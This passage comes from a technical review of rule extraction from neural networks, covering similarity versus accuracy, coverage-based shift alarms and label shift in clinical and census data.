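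However, the accuracies don't prove that similarity fell. On the middle of the same heart data, they are consistent with any similarity from 78.8% to 98.4%. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, shows why similarity has to be measured. He trained a network on districts in the middle 80% by income to predict California house prices, fitted a linear formula to the network's outputs, and tested both on the richest and poorest tenths. He measured similarity using R², the share of the variation in the network's output that the formula reproduces.

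| | Similarity (R²) | Network's typical error | Formula's typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Lowest incomes | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Highest incomes | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

At high incomes, the formula became more accurate than the network with no loss of similarity. At low incomes, similarity fell sharply and the formula was still less accurate than the network. Part of that drop may come from using R², which falls when the network's outputs vary less, even if the gaps between network and formula stay the same size. Still, a change in which model is more accurate is a poor guide to whether their outputs have become less similar.

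### Fewer conditions

Kodavanti and colleagues also searched for rule sets that matched the network and used few conditions, keeping those that no other candidate beat on both goals. At the 95% split, the search cut the average number of conditions from 117 to 5.1 on the heart data, from 64.4 to 2.5 on the breast data and from 197 to 10.1 on the diabetes data.

Accuracy on the tails hardly changed, with an average gain of 0.1 points. It rose in four of the nine cases and fell in five, including a drop from 85.7% to 84.4% on the heart tails at the 95% split. These averages suggest that most of the conditions didn't help accuracy, a more modest conclusion than that of Kodavanti and colleagues, who take the cases that improved as evidence that short rule sets generalise better. The conditions may have increased similarity by copying details of the network that don't improve accuracy on the true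 labels, but the paper gives no figures to check this.

At the 80% split, the short breast rules have 1.5 conditions on average, so many of these rule sets can be little more than one threshold and a default. The missing coverage figures matter more with so few conditions, because the default may well classify most patients.

The researchers reported the rule set from each run that had the highest accuracy on the middle data. The paper defines accuracy as agreement with the true labels of held-out patients. If the researchers used that definition here, their choice favours rules that correct the network's errors over rules that copy the network, and it inflates the scores on the middle data. The scores on the tails are more reliable because the researchers didn't use them to choose the rules.

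### Random inputs as a different population

When Kodavanti and colleagues extract rules from random inputs instead of patient data, the inputs come from a different population than the patients. Drawing each value independently produces combinations that no patient has, such as a large adult's weight with a child's height.

The resulting rules were less accurate on real patients, by an average of 3.8 points in the middle of the data and 2.3 points in the tails. Accuracy fell most in the middle of the breast data at the 95% split, from 89.9% to 82.4%. In the tails of the heart data at the same split, it fell only from 85.7% to 83.4%, still well above the network's 71.9%. Kodavanti and colleagues think that the network's outputs are unreliable where it had little training data, and that the rules are partly fitted to those outputs.

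That is a drawback for making decisions, but it could help in describing the network. In the example with x1 and x2, it is impossible to tell from real inputs which feature the network tests, because the two always agree. They disagree in half of random inputs, so a search over those would soon show that the network tests x2. The rules would then keep their similarity to the network if the correlation broke down in a new population. They might match it less well on ordinary patients, because a short rule set that describes the whole input space has fewer conditions for the small part where patients are. Finding the size of this trade-off would require measuring similarity on both real and random inputs.

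### Census rules in other states and years

Unlike the clinical study, *Bern2Edge* reports coverage when the population changes. The researchers trained networks on 2018 census records from California to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and extracted rules from them. They tested the rules on held-out Californians from the same year, on people in Mississippi, Wyoming and West Virginia, and on Californians in 2019, 2021 and 2022. The figures are averages over five training runs, and the last row comes from the coverage identity.

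| | California 2018 | Other states | California, later years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network accuracy | 80.9% | 74.5% | 79.8% |
| Coverage | 90.1% | 85.8% | 90.2% |
| Covered accuracy | 80.3% | 76.4% | 78.7% |
| Total accuracy | 78.6% | 73.2% | 77.2% |
| Implied accuracy on uncovered inputs | 63% | 53% | 64% |

In the other states, the fallback tree is right about only 53% of the people whom no rule covers, little better than chance. These figures are plausible, unlike some from the paper's earlier census experiment. But the total accuracies in that experiment seemed too low, and if the ones here are too low in the same way, the fallback tree did better than 53%.

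*Bern2Edge* concludes that extraction does not add to the network's own losses. Total accuracy supports this, since it fell by 5.4 points across states for the rules and by 6.4 for the network. This comparison does not measure similarity, which the paper reports only for small random changes to telescope records. Changing each feature by up to a tenth of its standard deviation lowered similarity from 98.2% to 94.7%, on inputs that the rules covered and had classified correctly. People in another state can differ from Californians by much more than these small changes.

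### Falling coverage as a warning

Because the system flags every uncovered input, *Bern2Edge* argues that failures under a change of population appear as "measurable coverage drops rather than silent mispredictions". Across states, coverage did fall by 4.3 points. But the loss of 5.4 points in total accuracy has three parts:

- 3.3 points come from lower accuracy on inputs that the rules still cover.
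- 1.4 points come from lower accuracy on uncovered inputs.
- 0.7 points come from the move of some inputs from the rules to the less accurate fallback.

About 60% of the loss therefore occurs where a rule fires and there is no sign of a problem. Out of 1,000 people, the number of wrong answers rises from 178 to 202 among the covered and from 37 to 66 among the uncovered. By this count, slightly more than half of the extra mistakes are flagged as uncovered, mainly because more people are uncovered. Even so, three quarters of all the mistakes in the other states are on covered inputs.

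Total accuracy fell from 77.8% in 2019 to 76.7% in 2022, but the drop could not be seen in coverage, which rose slightly from 90.0% to 90.4%. The implied accuracy on uncovered inputs did not fall, so the whole loss was on covered inputs.

The likely reason is that the labels changed more than the inputs. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) compared American census data from different years within the same state, and found a shift of about 0.1 in the label but less than 0.01 in each of the other variables. As wages rise, a person of the same age, job and education becomes more likely to earn above the fixed $50,000 threshold. The same rules still apply to such people, but they predict the wrong label more often.

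Changes of this kind are common in tables of data about people. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues) examined 169 pairs of populations between which accuracy fell by more than eight points. The study reweighted each pair to a common mix of inputs, so any remaining difference had to come from the labels. Changed label patterns were the main cause in at least four fifths of the pairs. When income predictions were carried from California to Puerto Rico, accuracy fell by 10.3 points, and changed label patterns accounted for 89% of that loss. The same group later extended the work to eight data sets, and *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) again found changed label patterns to be the most frequent problem.

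A fall in coverage can still be used to detect changed inputs if the batches are large enough. In a batch of 100 people, coverage of 90.1% has a standard error of three percentage points, so a fall to 85.8% could easily be chance. Detecting this fall 95% of the time, with a false alarm rate of 5%, requires about 620 people per batch.

Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022), in *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, developed a formal version for networks that may decline to answer. Coverage there is the share of inputs on which the network's confidence exceeds a threshold. Their method calculates bounds that coverage should rarely violate at each of several thresholds, using a sample of the original population, and raises an alarm when a recent batch of unlabelled inputs violates them. It generally detected various alterations to photographs better than standard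 statistical tests did. Using several thresholds makes the method more sensitive than using one. With rules, one could similarly track how often each rule fires, since total coverage can stay at 90% while one rule fires twice as often and another half as often.

Sets of possible labels, as in conformal prediction, can also signal unfamiliar inputs by growing larger. *Evidential Rule Learning for Interpretable Classification with Abstention* (2026) tested this on a rule learner whose sets should contain the true label 90% of the time. With noise of one standard deviation added to every feature, ordinary conformal sets contained the true label only 55.0% of the time and still averaged just 1.09 labels. Sets based on the rules' evidence grew from an average of 1.35 labels to 4.10 and contained the true label 77.3% of the time. The signal was weaker in a more realistic test, with training on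 the lower half of a feature's range and testing on the upper half. In that test, the evidence-based sets averaged only 1.36 labels and contained the true label 69.7% of the time, compared with 66.7% for ordinary conformal sets.

An alarm that uses only inputs and model outputs cannot detect a change in the labels alone. Detecting one requires true labels from the new population, and Liu and colleagues show how to choose which part of that population to label. They fit one model of income for California and another for Puerto Rico, then use a shallow decision tree to find where the two models differ most. One branch contains college-educated people who work full-time in fields such as management, finance, law and education. Adding 250 labelled Puerto Ricans from this group to the training data improved accuracy more than adding 250 chosen at random. When they instead added each person's English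 proficiency as a feature, the loss in accuracy between California and Puerto Rico shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. The same feature made no significant difference for South Dakota.
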